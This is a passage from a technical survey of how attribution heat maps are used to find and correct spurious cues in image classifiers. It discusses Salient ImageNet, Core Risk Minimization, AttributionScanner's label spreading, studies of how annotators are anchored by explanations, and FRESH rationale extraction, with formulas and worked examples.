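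Sakib and colleagues treat a strong effect from outside the mask as a fault. However, if a segmentation model has learned to rely on rails, its output should change when they disappear, and a faithful map of that model should highlight them. With the gradient method on PASCAL VOC, the average outside effect was about 2.57 for one network but about 0.27 and 0.12 for two others. These differences may come from the networks as well as the attribution method, so the measure alone cannot separate model errors from explanation errors.

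Developers can apply the same idea to the classifier that produced the pseudo-labels. If its maps highlight rails, developers can replace the rails with plausible ground and make a similar change elsewhere in the photograph as a control. If the "train" score barely changes, the map may be wrong, or the train alone may be enough for the prediction. To distinguish these cases, they should also remove the train and leave the rails. If the score then stays high, the classifier does use the rails, and the map correctly highlighted them.

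## Salient ImageNet and the extension of a few human judgements to many images

A person can easily see that rails are not part of a train, but marking this by hand in a million photographs is impractical. For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) therefore asked people about a few photographs for each visual cue and used software to extend their answers to many more. The dataset adds masks to ImageNet photographs. Each mask marks either a core feature, which is part of the labelled object, or a spurious feature, which only tends to occur with it.

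### From five photographs to a whole class

Singla and Feizi used a robust ResNet-50, a network whose training included images altered to mislead it. The internal features of such networks often respond to things that people recognise, such as a bird's head or water. The network's last layer before the class scores has 2,048 features, too many to inspect for every class, so the researchers ranked them by importance:

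$$IV_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average activity of feature $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the feature's weight in the score for that class. Their product is the feature's average contribution to the score. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important features for each class.

Five workers from an online marketplace then judged each class-feature pair. They saw the five images that activated the feature most, a heat map of where it responded in each, and a version of each image altered to strengthen the response. The altered images help when a heat map covers two things. In one example, the map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the feature responded to the wires. A feature counted as core for a class if most workers judged that it focused on the main object, and as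 spurious if most judged that it focused on the background or a separate object. The label depends on the class, so a feature that responds to mountains is core for "volcano" but spurious for "alpine ibex".

In the last step, software ranked the roughly 1,300 training images of the class by the feature's activity and selected the top 65. It gave each of these images the workers' verdict on the feature and used the image's own heat map as the mask, without anyone inspecting the image first. This method spreads labels using a single number per image, whereas the tool AttributionScanner spreads them over a graph of similar images.

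The first version of Salient ImageNet covered 232 classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended it to all 1,000, which gave 5,000 class-feature pairs. Workers judged 4,370 of these pairs core and 630 spurious. At least one feature was spurious for 357 classes, and all five were spurious for 15 of them.

The project's website, the University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset*, lists 6,405,835 masks, five for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. To classify the features, workers looked at 25,000 heat maps, about one for every 256 masks. For the mountain feature and "alpine ibex", three workers placed the focus on the background or a separate object, and two placed it on the animal. If one of those three had chosen the animal, the masks for that feature would have changed from spurious to core on every ibex photograph.

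### The check on new photographs

Applying a judgement about a feature to new images works only if the feature responds to the same thing in those images. In the first version, Singla and Feizi showed workers, for each spurious feature, the five of the 65 images that activated it most and the five that activated it least. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers said that the maps highlighted the same attribute in both groups.

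The 2022 check covered all 5,000 pairs and reached further down the ranking, to the top 260 images, about a fifth of each class. For each pair, the researchers took the five least active of these images and ten others at random, and arranged the 15 heat maps in three panels by activity. Five workers were asked whether any map differed from at least three others in its panel, and whether all three panels showed the same attribute. Singla and colleagues passed a pair if most workers answered "same" to both questions. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), which shares some authors with the first paper, describes what appears to be the same study but gives a stricter rule, that four of the five workers had to agree. Both papers report that 4,763 pairs passed, or 95.26%.

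That average mostly reflects the core features, which make up 87% of the pairs. Core features passed in 96.48% of cases, but spurious features, which developers most need to locate, passed in only 86.83%.

The 95.26% is also a share of pairs rather than masks. If a tenth of the 260 maps for a feature were wrong, and the errors were spread evenly, a sample of 15 would contain none of them about one time in five. The workers were judging consistency, so a feature that the first group had wrongly marked as core could easily pass if its maps kept highlighting the same thing.

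Most of the published masks are outside the range this check sampled. The top 260 images for all 5,000 features account for 1.3 million masks, about a fifth of the total. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the masks for the other 80% of images may be less reliable.

### Where a feature responds and what a prediction needs

A mask shows where one internal feature of the robust network responds. It is one unweighted term of the sum that makes up a class activation map, so it describes the feature accurately, apart from the imprecision of the coarse grid. But it doesn't establish that a prediction depends on the highlighted region. A feature may respond to water and raise the score for a duck even though the duck alone would have been enough for the prediction. Developers also usually want to examine other networks, and the masks don't directly describe those networks' internal features.

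Wang and colleagues defend using one network by arguing that the data determine which patterns predict a class, so most networks will learn the main ones. In their experiments, the effects of corrupting feature regions in a ResNet and a vision transformer were strongly correlated ($r^2 = 0.724$). This supports using the masks to find cues worth testing, but about a quarter of the variation is unexplained, so a cue needs a separate test on each classifier.

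Singla and Feizi ran such a test by adding random noise to the masked region:

$$x^* = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $m$ is the mask, with values from 0 to 1, $z$ is Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. They chose noise over black patches because the patches would make the images more out-of-distribution. At $\sigma = 0.25$, people can still recognise the content, so a classifier should ideally give the same answer.

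The clearest case was "drake", the male duck. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the intact photographs. Adding noise to the region of any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, adding noise to at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than adding noise to some core feature.

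Adding noise to the head had little effect, so noise alone probably does not explain the drop for "drake". Water usually covers more of the picture than a head does, so its mask may add more noise in total, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends across classes after equalising the average amount. These results are good evidence that the classifier used the surroundings, but weaker evidence that it ignored the bird, because a classifier may still recognise a slightly noisy head. Unlike in a planted-cue test, nobody knew in advance which features the classifier used.

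### Measuring reliance across classes

Singla and Feizi defined two averages to compare whole models. Core accuracy is a model's accuracy when noise is added to spurious regions, and spurious accuracy is its accuracy when noise is added to core regions. A good model should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. In four standard networks, noise in core regions and noise in spurious regions lowered accuracy by similar amounts. The researchers took this to mean that the networks did not distinguish between the two kinds of region.

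Singla and colleagues later pointed out that the comparison had serious flaws. It used different images for the two averages, and the masks could overlap, so noise meant for the background sometimes covered much of the object. In the 2022 version, they used the same images for both averages, enlarged the core mask to cover more of the object, and treated everything outside it as non-core. This removes most of the overlap, but if a mask misses a duck's tail even after enlargement, noise on the tail counts as noise on the background.

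A model that tolerates noise well will have high values for both averages, whatever it relies on. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) is meant to correct for this:

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{C - S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{C+S}{2}$$

$C$ is core accuracy and $S$ is spurious accuracy. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the denominator is the largest gap that two accuracies with the average $\bar a$ can have. A model with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 has a gap of 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, so its RCS is 0.33. A model with accuracies of 0.55 and 0.45 has the same gap out of a possible 1, so its RCS is 0.10.

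Among 42 pretrained models, convolutional networks had an average RCS of 0.41 and transformers 0.23. Singla and colleagues concluded that transformers relied more on spurious features. Two convolutional networks differed by 0.37 points in accuracy on intact images but by 9.23 points in core accuracy.

Wang and colleagues, who include all three developers of RCS, later objected that the noise test uses artificial images and that its results depend too much on the strength and form of the noise. They also consider it unfair to compare different kinds of model, because some, especially vision transformers, are trained on noisy images. RCS adjusts for average tolerance to noise but not for how noise on each region affects a particular model, so the ranking of transformers below convolutional networks is doubtful.

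Their alternative uses only natural photographs. They rank the images of a class by how strongly the class's spurious features are active, and compare a model's accuracy at the top and bottom of the ranking. All 89 models they tested did worse on images without the usual cues. But because this method doesn't intervene on the images, the fall in accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the missing cues. An otter on land, for example, may be harder to recognise because of its pose as well as the missing water.

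### Core Risk Minimization

The masks can also train a new model. Core Risk Minimization, the method that Singla and colleagues proposed, adds noise to the non-core part of each training image while leaving the core part intact:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x + z \odot (1-c)),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The core mask is $c$, the label is $y$, and $\ell$ is the usual training loss for a model $f$ with parameters $\theta$. If a mask is missing, setting $c$ to 1 everywhere removes the noise and restores ordinary training. The noise weakens the background without deleting it because context can be useful. For example, the flame in a photograph of a burning matchstick may hide the stick but is still evidence that one is there.

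Singla and colleagues drew one noise sample per image. They left out the noise for randomly chosen batches because networks trained only on noisy images became less accurate on images without noise. They also tried saliency regularisation, which penalises large gradients of the loss in the non-core region. The table shows the average and variation across four runs of a ResNet-50.

| Training | Accuracy on intact images | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
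|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% | 52.02% ± 1.95 | 12.12% ± 1.75 | 0.624 ± 0.035 |
| Noise on non-core regions | 73.74% | 59.23% ± 6.36 | 11.49% ± 5.67 | 0.692 ± 0.102 |
| Saliency regularisation | 75.06% | 54.37% ± 1.66 | 12.37% ± 2.39 | 0.633 ± 0.053 |
| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% ± 2.92 | 8.97% ± 2.95 | 0.759 ± 0.063 |

The combination raised core accuracy by almost 12 points without reducing accuracy on intact images. However, the training and the test both add noise to the non-core region, so a network could learn to ignore noisy regions and still use the water in clean photographs. Saliency regularisation adds no noise, and on its own it barely changed RCS. Testing the trained networks on drakes away from water would give better evidence of what they use in ordinary photographs.

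The training masks were also less reliable than the test masks. To get enough data, the researchers applied the maps of all core features to every training image of the class, even when a feature hardly responded to the image. If the map misses the bird in such an image, training adds noise to the bird and leaves part of the background without noise.

### Later uses and tests

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, used the masks to train models with a stronger gradient penalty. Penalising the gradient only at the training image leaves the possibility that it is large a short distance away. They therefore penalise the largest gradient found near the image, which in the notation above is

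$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon} \bigl\lVert (1-c) \odot \nabla_x f\bigl(x + (1-c)\odot\xi\bigr) \bigr\rVert$$

where $\xi$ is a small change to the non-core pixels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible, so one version searches for it with the methods used to create misleading images. On Salient ImageNet, this version raised RCS from 0.485 to 0.685 with the same accuracy as ordinary training, 99.10%. The older penalty reached only 0.516 and reduced accuracy to 95.53%.

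Ghitu and colleagues report variation between runs for their other datasets but not for this one. Their penalty also makes the model insensitive to small changes in the background, which is close to what the noise test measures. A model can pass such a test and still change its prediction when grass replaces the water. Their experiments on other datasets suggest that annotation quality matters more than quantity, which would favour training on the masks from the checked range rather than all 6.4 million.

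Another limitation is that workers saw only five features per class. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for combinations of internal features instead of single ones. They found spurious features for classes such as "koala" and "mountain bike", where workers had found none among the five features. A class without a spurious mask may therefore still have a spurious cue. Singla and Feizi also warn that heat maps may not reveal cues that have no particular location, such as a person's gender.

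Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, tested reliance without these masks or noise. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and can process the image with one patch missing, so the missing patch needs no replacement. The researchers removed each of the 196 patches in turn and recorded the fall in the model's confidence. They divided the largest fall from removing a patch outside a human-drawn box around the object by the largest fall from removing a patch inside the box.

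Salient ImageNet's workers judged all five features for "space bar" to be spurious, and a different kind of test supports their verdict. Among images that all three transformers classified correctly, the class had one of the three highest average ratios in each transformer, from 2.56 to 4.99. But the high ratios may be partly due to ImageNet's labels, since Kang and colleagues found nearly identical photographs under "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard". Removing single patches would also be a poor test for "drake", because the water fills many patches and a model can still use the rest when one is removed.

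## AttributionScanner and the spreading of labels between images with similar explanations

Salient ImageNet extends a human judgment to other photographs using the activity of one internal feature, while *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) uses heat maps. It sorts photographs into groups, called slices, in which an image classifier seems to rely on the same visual cue. A developer marks a few slices as core or spurious, an algorithm scores the rest, and the developer retrains the classifier with noise on the spurious regions.

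Some tools of this kind need written descriptions of the photographs, or a separate model to write them, and that model may know little about a specialised subject. Others group photographs by the classifier's internal features, but developers have to look through individual photographs to work out why the classifier fails on a group. AttributionScanner also needs only the labelled photographs and the classifier, but it depends heavily on one attribution method, Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's maps determine how the tool groups the photographs, what the developer sees, how the marks spread and which pixels receive noise.

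### From heat maps to slices

The convolutional layers of the classifier turn each photograph into a grid of feature vectors $r_p$, one for each position $p$. AttributionScanner computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, shrinks it to the size of this grid, and uses its values $M_p$ as weights in an average:

$$a = \frac{\sum_p M_p\, r_p}{\sum_p M_p}$$

Suppose the grid has only two positions, one showing hair, with the vector (1, 0), and one showing a studio backdrop, with the vector (0, 1). A plain average is (0.5, 0.5) whichever region the classifier relied on. If the map gives the hair a weight of 0.2 and the backdrop 0.8, the weighted average is (0.2, 0.8). A faulty map that reverses the weights gives (0.8, 0.2), which places the photograph among those where the classifier relied on hair.

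The average also depends on what the highlighted region looks like, so two photographs in which the classifier used the background can be far apart if one background is a lake and the other a forest.

The tool then reduces each vector to two coordinates with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together, and groups the points into clusters with k-means. Xuan and colleagues increased the number of clusters until the heat maps within each cluster looked consistent. They used 50 clusters in both case studies because a rare problem could go unnoticed in a large cluster.

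AttributionScanner checked the grouping by comparing the heat maps of the nearest neighbours of three random points. The neighbours had similar maps when the tool used weighted averages but not when it used the original features. Three points are very little evidence, and the result follows partly from the method, because the weights came from the same maps. The check suggests that the slices are consistent with Grad-CAM, but it doesn't show that they are consistent with the classifier.

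### What the developer sees and marks

AttributionScanner uses feature inversion to summarise each slice with a synthetic picture. It starts from a random image and adjusts the pixels until the network's features resemble the slice's average vector. It arranges the pictures in a mosaic with similar slices close together. The developer can open a slice to see its photographs and heat maps, and can sort the slices by accuracy.

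The first case study used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. Xuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish gray hair from other hair, with 98.03% accuracy. Two slices lay apart from the others in the mosaic, and their pictures resembled gray hair. The experts using the tool checked the heat maps and marked both slices as core. The tool then assigned high spuriousness scores to many slices on the other side of the mosaic. The classifier was always right on some of these slices, but their heat maps highlighted mouths and eyes.

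The second case study used Waterbirds, which consists of birds cut out of one set of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier can use the background to predict the label. The experts began with the least accurate slice, where the maps highlighted water, and marked it as spurious. Another slice, with land backgrounds, was not close to it but received a high score. The classifier had misclassified many waterbirds in that slice as landbirds. The experts knew how the dataset had been built, although they agreed to proceed as if they didn't, so this was not a blind test of whether the tool reveals an unknown cue.

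Different evidence supports these two findings. One would expect a classifier that uses backgrounds to make mistakes on waterbirds with land behind them, and anyone can count those mistakes without a heat map. The slices with mouths and eyes contain no mistakes, so the evidence for a spurious cue there comes almost entirely from Grad-CAM.

### The spreading algorithm

AttributionScanner spreads labels with an algorithm that Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues designed in 2003 for datasets with only a few labels. The algorithm, described in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, assumes that points usually have the same label if they are close together or belong to the same larger structure. In the paper's illustration, the points form two interlocking crescents, each with one labelled point. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled point gets parts of both crescents wrong.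 The algorithm labels both correctly because it spreads the labels gradually from neighbour to neighbour, along the curves.

The algorithm first gives every pair of points a weight, which is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points:

$$W_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad W_{ii} = 0$$

In AttributionScanner each point is a slice. The setting $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The next step divides each weight by the square roots of the two points' total weights, so that points with many neighbours don't dominate:

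$$S = D^{-1/2}\, W D^{-1/2}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j W_{ij}$$

The table $Y$ holds the developer's marks. It has one row for each slice and one column each for "core" and "spurious", with a 1 where the developer made a mark and 0 everywhere else. The algorithm repeatedly updates a table of scores $F$ of the same shape:

$$F(t+1) = \alpha S F(t) + (1-\alpha)\, Y$$

At each step, a slice takes a share $\alpha$ of its new score from its neighbours and the rest from its own mark, if it has one. The scores converge whatever their starting values, because $\alpha$ is below 1 and multiplying by $S$ cannot make them grow without limit. At the end, another update changes nothing, so $F^* = \alpha S F^* + (1-\alpha)Y$. Solving for $F^*$ gives the closed form, where $I$ is the identity matrix:

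$$F^* = (1-\alpha)(I - \alpha S)^{-1}\, Y$$

A slice's spuriousness can then be calculated by dividing its spurious score by the sum of its two scores. Zhou and colleagues also describe a variant that replaces $S$ with $D^{-1}W$, which makes each update a weighted average of the neighbours' scores.

The method works well when similar items share a label, as handwritten digits that look alike nearly always do. In an experiment with 3,874 handwritten digits from 1 to 4, a version that allowed for shifts of one pixel had an error rate of about 1% with 30 labeled examples. It is less certain that slices with similar weighted features should get the same label, because the same region can be core for one class and spurious for another, like the mountains behind the ibex.

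Spreading labels between slices instead of single photographs also saves computation. *Probabilistic Label Spreading* (2026) notes that the computation needed to invert a dense matrix rises with the cube of the number of points. This is manageable with 50 slices, but it wouldn't be with 200,000 photographs unless the developer left out the weak links and used a faster solver. However, one mark then covers every photograph in a slice. If all of CelebA were divided into 50 slices, the average slice would contain about 4,000 photographs.

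Xuan and colleagues say that a single mark is enough to score all the other slices, but the published algorithm cannot do this usefully. If the developer marks only core slices, the spurious column of $Y$ contains only zeros, so every score in that column stays at zero. In the CelebA study, however, the tool assigned high spuriousness to some slices after the experts had marked only two core ones. It presumably treated distance from a core slice as a sign of a spurious cue. If so, it would also flag unusual slices where the classifier works properly.

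### Four slices in a chain

A small example shows how an error in a heat map affects the scores. Suppose four slices are linked in a chain, A–B–C–D. The developer has marked A as core, with a score of 0, and D as spurious, with a score of 1. B is in fact spurious. For simplicity, the marked scores stay fixed and each unmarked slice takes the weighted mean of its neighbours' scores.

With a correct map, the three links have weights of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so B is much more similar to C than to A. The scores must satisfy

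$$B = \frac{0.1 \times 0 + 0.9\,C}{1.0}, \qquad C = \frac{0.9\,B + 0.9 \times 1}{1.8}$$

which gives 0.82 for B and 0.91 for C. An error can then enter in two ways. In the first, a wrong map makes B resemble A, and the weights become 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. In the second, the weights are correct, but the developer looks at a misleading map and marks B as core.

| Situation | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|
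| Correct map | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Wrong map moves B towards A | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Correct weights, but the developer marks B as core | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both errors together | 0 | 0.90 |

The grouping error ruins B's score but leaves C's unchanged, because B moves closer to A and away from C. The marking error does more damage because B is still closely linked to C and passes the false mark to it. When both errors occur, the weak link between B and C again protects C. A false human mark therefore does the most harm when the rest of the graph is correct.

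Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022) analyse the kind of spreading used in this example in *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*. They prove an upper limit on the average error. The limit rises as points get further from the nearest mark, and as more of the link weight joins points with different true labels. If C is also truly spurious, A–B is the only link between slices with different true labels. The limit for this small graph is then proportional to the weight of that link divided by the total weight of the links to marked slices. The wrong map raises this ratio from 0.1 to 0.5, and the actual average error of B and C rises from 0.14 to 0.50. But the proof assumes every mark is correct, so it doesn't cover the case where a developer has marked B as core.

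The setting $\alpha$ can matter as much as the map. Zhou and colleagues used 0.99, which lets marks spread far, but the default in the software library that AttributionScanner uses is 0.2, according to scikit-learn's *sklearn.semi supervised.LabelSpreading*. With this default and the matrix $S$, B's spuriousness is 0.23 even when the map is correct. The mark on A reaches B in one step, and the mark on D needs two. Each step multiplies a mark's influence by 0.2 and by the adjusted weight of the link, which is 0.32 for A–B, 0.67 for B–C and 0.71 for C–D. A's influence on B is therefore about 0.063, and D's is 0.019. The variant with $D^{-1}W$ gives 0.48, which is still below one half. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, $S$ gives 0.74. These figures are illustrative, because a graph of 50 slices has many more links. A developer could easily try several values of $\alpha$ and distrust any slice whose classification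 changes.

### Repair with the same maps

The last step uses Core Risk Minimization, the noise training developed with Salient ImageNet, in a modified form. The developer exports the slices with high spuriousness, and the software adds noise to the highlighted part of each photograph:

$$x' = x + m \odot z$$

Here $m$ is the heat map and $z$ is random noise. The original method adds noise everywhere except on the core feature, using masks for features that people had judged. AttributionScanner adds it only where Grad-CAM highlights the supposed spurious feature. If the map highlights only the mouth when the classifier also used the eyes, the eyes get no noise, and the retrained classifier can keep using them.

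When the classifier relied on a photograph's backdrop but the heat map highlights the hair, the error passes through all four steps. The photograph's weighted average resembles those of photographs where the classifier did rely on hair, so the tool groups them together. The developer sees hair in the mosaic tile and heat maps and marks the slice as core, which lowers the spuriousness of similar slices. Because the slice is labeled core, its photographs receive no noise, and the classifier continues to rely on the backdrop.

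The opposite mistake can make a sound classifier worse. If a slice where the classifier correctly uses hair receives a high spuriousness score, perhaps because it lies far from the marked core slices, the software adds noise to the hair. The labels stay the same, so retraining pushes the classifier to rely on other features. The map is faithful here, and the error comes from the spreading.

*SLIM* (Xuan, 2024) takes a related approach that needs human judgements of the model's attention for fewer than 3% of images. It then builds a smaller training set with better-balanced features instead of relying on a complicated training method. Errors in the judgements could still lead to a poor selection of images.

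### Results on CelebA and Waterbirds

The experts marked five slices in CelebA and six in Waterbirds as spurious. Xuan and colleagues then compared the original classifier with two retrained ones. For the first, they added noise only to the marked slices, and for the second, they also used the spread scores to choose slices. They evaluated all three classifiers with the measures from Salient ImageNet: core accuracy (with noise on spurious regions), spurious accuracy (with noise on core regions) and relative core sensitivity (RCS).

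| Dataset and training | Accuracy on intact images | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, original | 98.03% | 97.21% | 97.62% | 0.068 |
| CelebA, marked slices | 98.03% | 98.02% | 96.93% | 0.216 |
| CelebA, spread scores | 98.08% | 98.16% | 96.02% | 0.369 |
| Waterbirds, original | 85.74% | 82.99% | 82.83% | 0.005 |
| Waterbirds, marked slices | 89.57% | 86.41% | 79.82% | 0.195 |
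| Waterbirds, spread scores | 90.41% | 87.41% | 77.90% | 0.274 |

On CelebA, RCS increases more than fivefold although no accuracy changes by as much as two percentage points. This is possible because RCS is the gap between two accuracies as a share of the largest possible gap, which is only about 5 points when the accuracies average about 97.5%. A one-point gap therefore gives an RCS of about 0.2.

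The first row of the table contains an error. Its core accuracy is lower than its spurious accuracy, so the formula gives an RCS of about −0.079, but the printed value is 0.068. The core accuracy is probably misprinted. The paper gives the CelebA accuracies to five decimal places, and all the others correspond to whole numbers of photographs in a validation set of 19,867. If the original classifier made 413 errors, its core accuracy would be 97.92% and its RCS would be 0.0677, which rounds to the printed value. The Waterbirds baseline has a similar but much smaller discrepancy.

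If this correction is right, the classifier trained with spread scores made 365 errors with noise on the spurious regions, only 48 fewer than the original classifier. With noise on the core regions, errors rose from 473 to 791. The RCS is therefore higher mainly because the retrained classifier does worse when the hair is noisy. This may mean that it relies more on hair, or that it learned to tolerate noise only where training had added it.

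The original hair classifier also provides some evidence against the diagnosis. It made 392 errors on intact photographs, so adding noise to the supposedly spurious regions caused only about 21 more. The noise may have been too weak to hide a mouth, or the problem may affect only a few slices, but this result gives little support to the claim that the classifier was "largely biased" by such features. The high accuracies may also reflect an uneven dataset. If few of the celebrities have gray hair, a classifier that always output "not gray" would have high accuracy wherever the noise was added.

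The Waterbirds results are more convincing because errors on intact photographs also fell, from 171 to 115 out of 1,199. Most of this improvement came from the experts' own marks. Spreading them to further slices corrected only ten more photographs, which could easily be chance. Xuan and colleagues did not compare their method with adding noise to random regions, so some of the benefit may come from training on noisy images in general. All the figures come from the validation sets, which developers normally use to adjust a model's settings, although Waterbirds has a separate test set of 5,794 photographs.

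Xuan and colleagues do not specify which masks they used to separate core from spurious regions in this evaluation. The only masks they describe come from Grad-CAM. If they used these, any errors in the maps would affect both the training and the evaluation. They also compare Grad-CAM maps before and after retraining, and the later maps highlight hair and birds. This comparison can show that the maps changed, but if Grad-CAM missed a shortcut before retraining, it could miss it afterwards too.

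A developer could avoid the problem with Waterbirds, because its makers cut the birds out of other photographs and so know exactly which pixels belong to each bird. The developer could use these outlines for the noise test, or paste the same bird onto land and then onto water and count how often the prediction changes. Even measuring accuracy separately for waterbirds on land would be informative, because an overall average can hide poor results for a rare combination of bird and background.

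### Choosing Grad-CAM because it passed sanity checks

Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute the reliability of such explanations, and they rely on two safeguards. One is using Grad-CAM, which they justify by saying that it is widely used and passed the randomisation check of Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. But passing that check shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights, and Grad-CAM did not reliably find planted cues.

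AttributionScanner extends the same defence to feature inversion, but the study it cites tested heat maps. Feature inversion also cannot independently check the Grad-CAM maps here. Each synthetic picture is made to match an average weighted by Grad-CAM, so a wrong map will also produce a wrong picture.

In the hair study, Grad-CAM is unlikely to be far wrong about the raw class score. A ResNet-50 is a CAM-type network, so before Grad-CAM drops the negative values, its map from the last feature maps shows exactly how that score divides over the grid. But if the classifier has two outputs, its answer depends on the difference between the scores for "gray" and "not gray". A mouth that raised both scores equally would be highlighted in either map without affecting the answer, which could lead a developer to mark the slice wrongly.

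AttributionScanner also accepts other attribution methods, including RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the model's score changes. A developer could build the slices once with Grad-CAM and once with RISE, then inspect the photographs that change slices, since those most need an independent test.

### Relying on the user to override the tool

The other safeguard is the person who inspects the slices and can correct any score. Whether this works depends on the type of error. In the CelebA study, the experts found photographs of people whose hair was not gray but was labelled "gray hair". They could see this from the photograph and the label, without knowing how the classifier worked. Experts could also correct a spreading error if a slice had a low spuriousness score but all its maps highlighted water.

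An unfaithful map is much harder to detect. With the hair model, users are likely to question a faithful map that highlights the backdrop and accept an unfaithful one that highlights the hair.

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied how explanations affect people who label data. In active learning, people label the examples that a model is most uncertain about. The researchers recruited people through an online marketplace to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, and analysed the answers of 36 participants. One group saw only the person's details. Another also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a chart of the five features that contributed most to it. Each participant labelled 20 cases for a model at an early stage of training and 20 for one at a late stage.

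Participants who had done well in practice trials were more accurate with the charts than with the prediction alone, while those who had done badly were less accurate. Participants who knew little about the task agreed with wrong predictions more often when they also saw an explanation. Ghai and colleagues call this an anchoring effect and had expected the opposite. The findings are tentative because each group had only 12 people and the p-values were 0.03 for accuracy and 0.05 for wrong agreement. Ghai and colleagues found no significant harm to the models that learned from these labels.

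Participants who saw explanations trusted the early model less and the late model more, whereas predictions alone did not have this effect. Explanations may therefore help people judge a model's overall quality, even if they lead some people to accept individual mistakes.

The charts in this study accurately explained predictions that were sometimes wrong, because the model was a logistic regression and each bar was a feature's value multiplied by its coefficient. The study does not measure how often people notice a false explanation. Noticing one is probably harder than noticing a wrong prediction, because participants in the income task could compare the prediction with official statistics, while AttributionScanner's users have no comparable reference for what a classifier used. Even an expert on hair is like a participant with little task knowledge when judging what influenced the network.

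In the more recent 200-person study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, users of SmoothGrad maps did not reject the faulty dog classifier even when warned about spurious cues.

Xuan and colleagues asked five machine-learning experts new to AttributionScanner to use it in the case studies. All five said they were confident in their findings, and three said that spreading the marks saved them effort. Two disagreed that the synthetic pictures alone were enough to understand a slice. The researchers planted no false heat maps, so the answers measure how useful the tool seemed, not how many errors its users would catch. A direct test would replace the heat maps of some slices with maps from a differently trained network and count how many the users question.

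The order in which the interface presents information may also affect users' judgements. After the first marks, users see a spuriousness score before they inspect the next slice, and the experts soon used these scores to work faster. If anchoring occurs here as well, users will confirm the algorithm's suggestions too readily. Hiding the score until the user has judged the slice would reduce this risk, but users would save less time. Where several people judge a slice, the tool could record their disagreement. In one of its experiments, *Probabilistic Label Spreading* uses the share of annotators who chose each class as a soft label. Applied here, this method would give a slice that three out of five people consider spurious a mark of 0.6.

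Xuan and colleagues also point out that the spreading assumes core and spurious slices lie far apart, which may be reasonable with two classes but not with ImageNet's thousand. Slices of huskies and king penguins can be far apart even if the classifier uses the animal in both. The paper proposes accounting for how similar the classes are. That would help when faithful maps show different animals, but it would not correct a slice that is misplaced because its map is wrong.

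Correcting such a slice requires evidence from outside the heat map. For each slice, a developer could run the replacement test described for train rails on a sample of photographs. The developer could then enter the result as a prior score in Pukdee and colleagues' version of label propagation, which weighs each unmarked point's prior score against its neighbours' scores. In the four-slice chain with the wrong map, if the test finds a spurious cue in both B and C, and the developer gives the finding as much weight as all of a slice's links together, B's score rises from 0.09 to 0.55. That score is still uncertain, but it is high enough to make someone look at the slice again.

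## Highlighted text passed to a second classifier

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) introduced FRESH (faithful rationale extraction from saliency thresholding), which deletes everything from a text except the highlighted words before training a second classifier on them. This goes further than AttributionScanner, which adds noise to the highlighted part of a photograph and leaves the rest in place. Jain, Pinter and colleagues call FRESH's explanations faithful by construction, because the final classifier could read only the words that a user sees as the reason for its prediction.

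### Three models in sequence

The first model in FRESH, called the support model, learns to classify full texts. FRESH discards this model's predictions and keeps only its attribution scores. Jain and colleagues computed the scores from either gradients or the attention weights from a special summary token to each word. A simple rule then selects a rationale of $k$ words, either the $k$ highest-scored words, wherever they are, or the $k$ consecutive words with the highest total score.

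The choice of rule can matter as much as the scores. Suppose a review reads "the plot drags but the acting is truly wonderful", with scores of 0.3 for "drags", 0.15 for "truly", 0.4 for "wonderful" and 0.02 for every other word. For $k = 2$, the first rule selects "drags" and "wonderful", while the second selects "truly wonderful" and omits the criticism.

The selected words can go straight to a new classifier, which learns to predict the original human labels from those words alone. They can also serve as pseudo-labels (1 for each word in the rationale, 0 for the rest) for training a separate extractor, whose selections then go to the classifier. Training the extractor on these pseudo-labels alone did not improve the results. Adding words marked by people helped slightly on medical abstracts but not on passages with questions.

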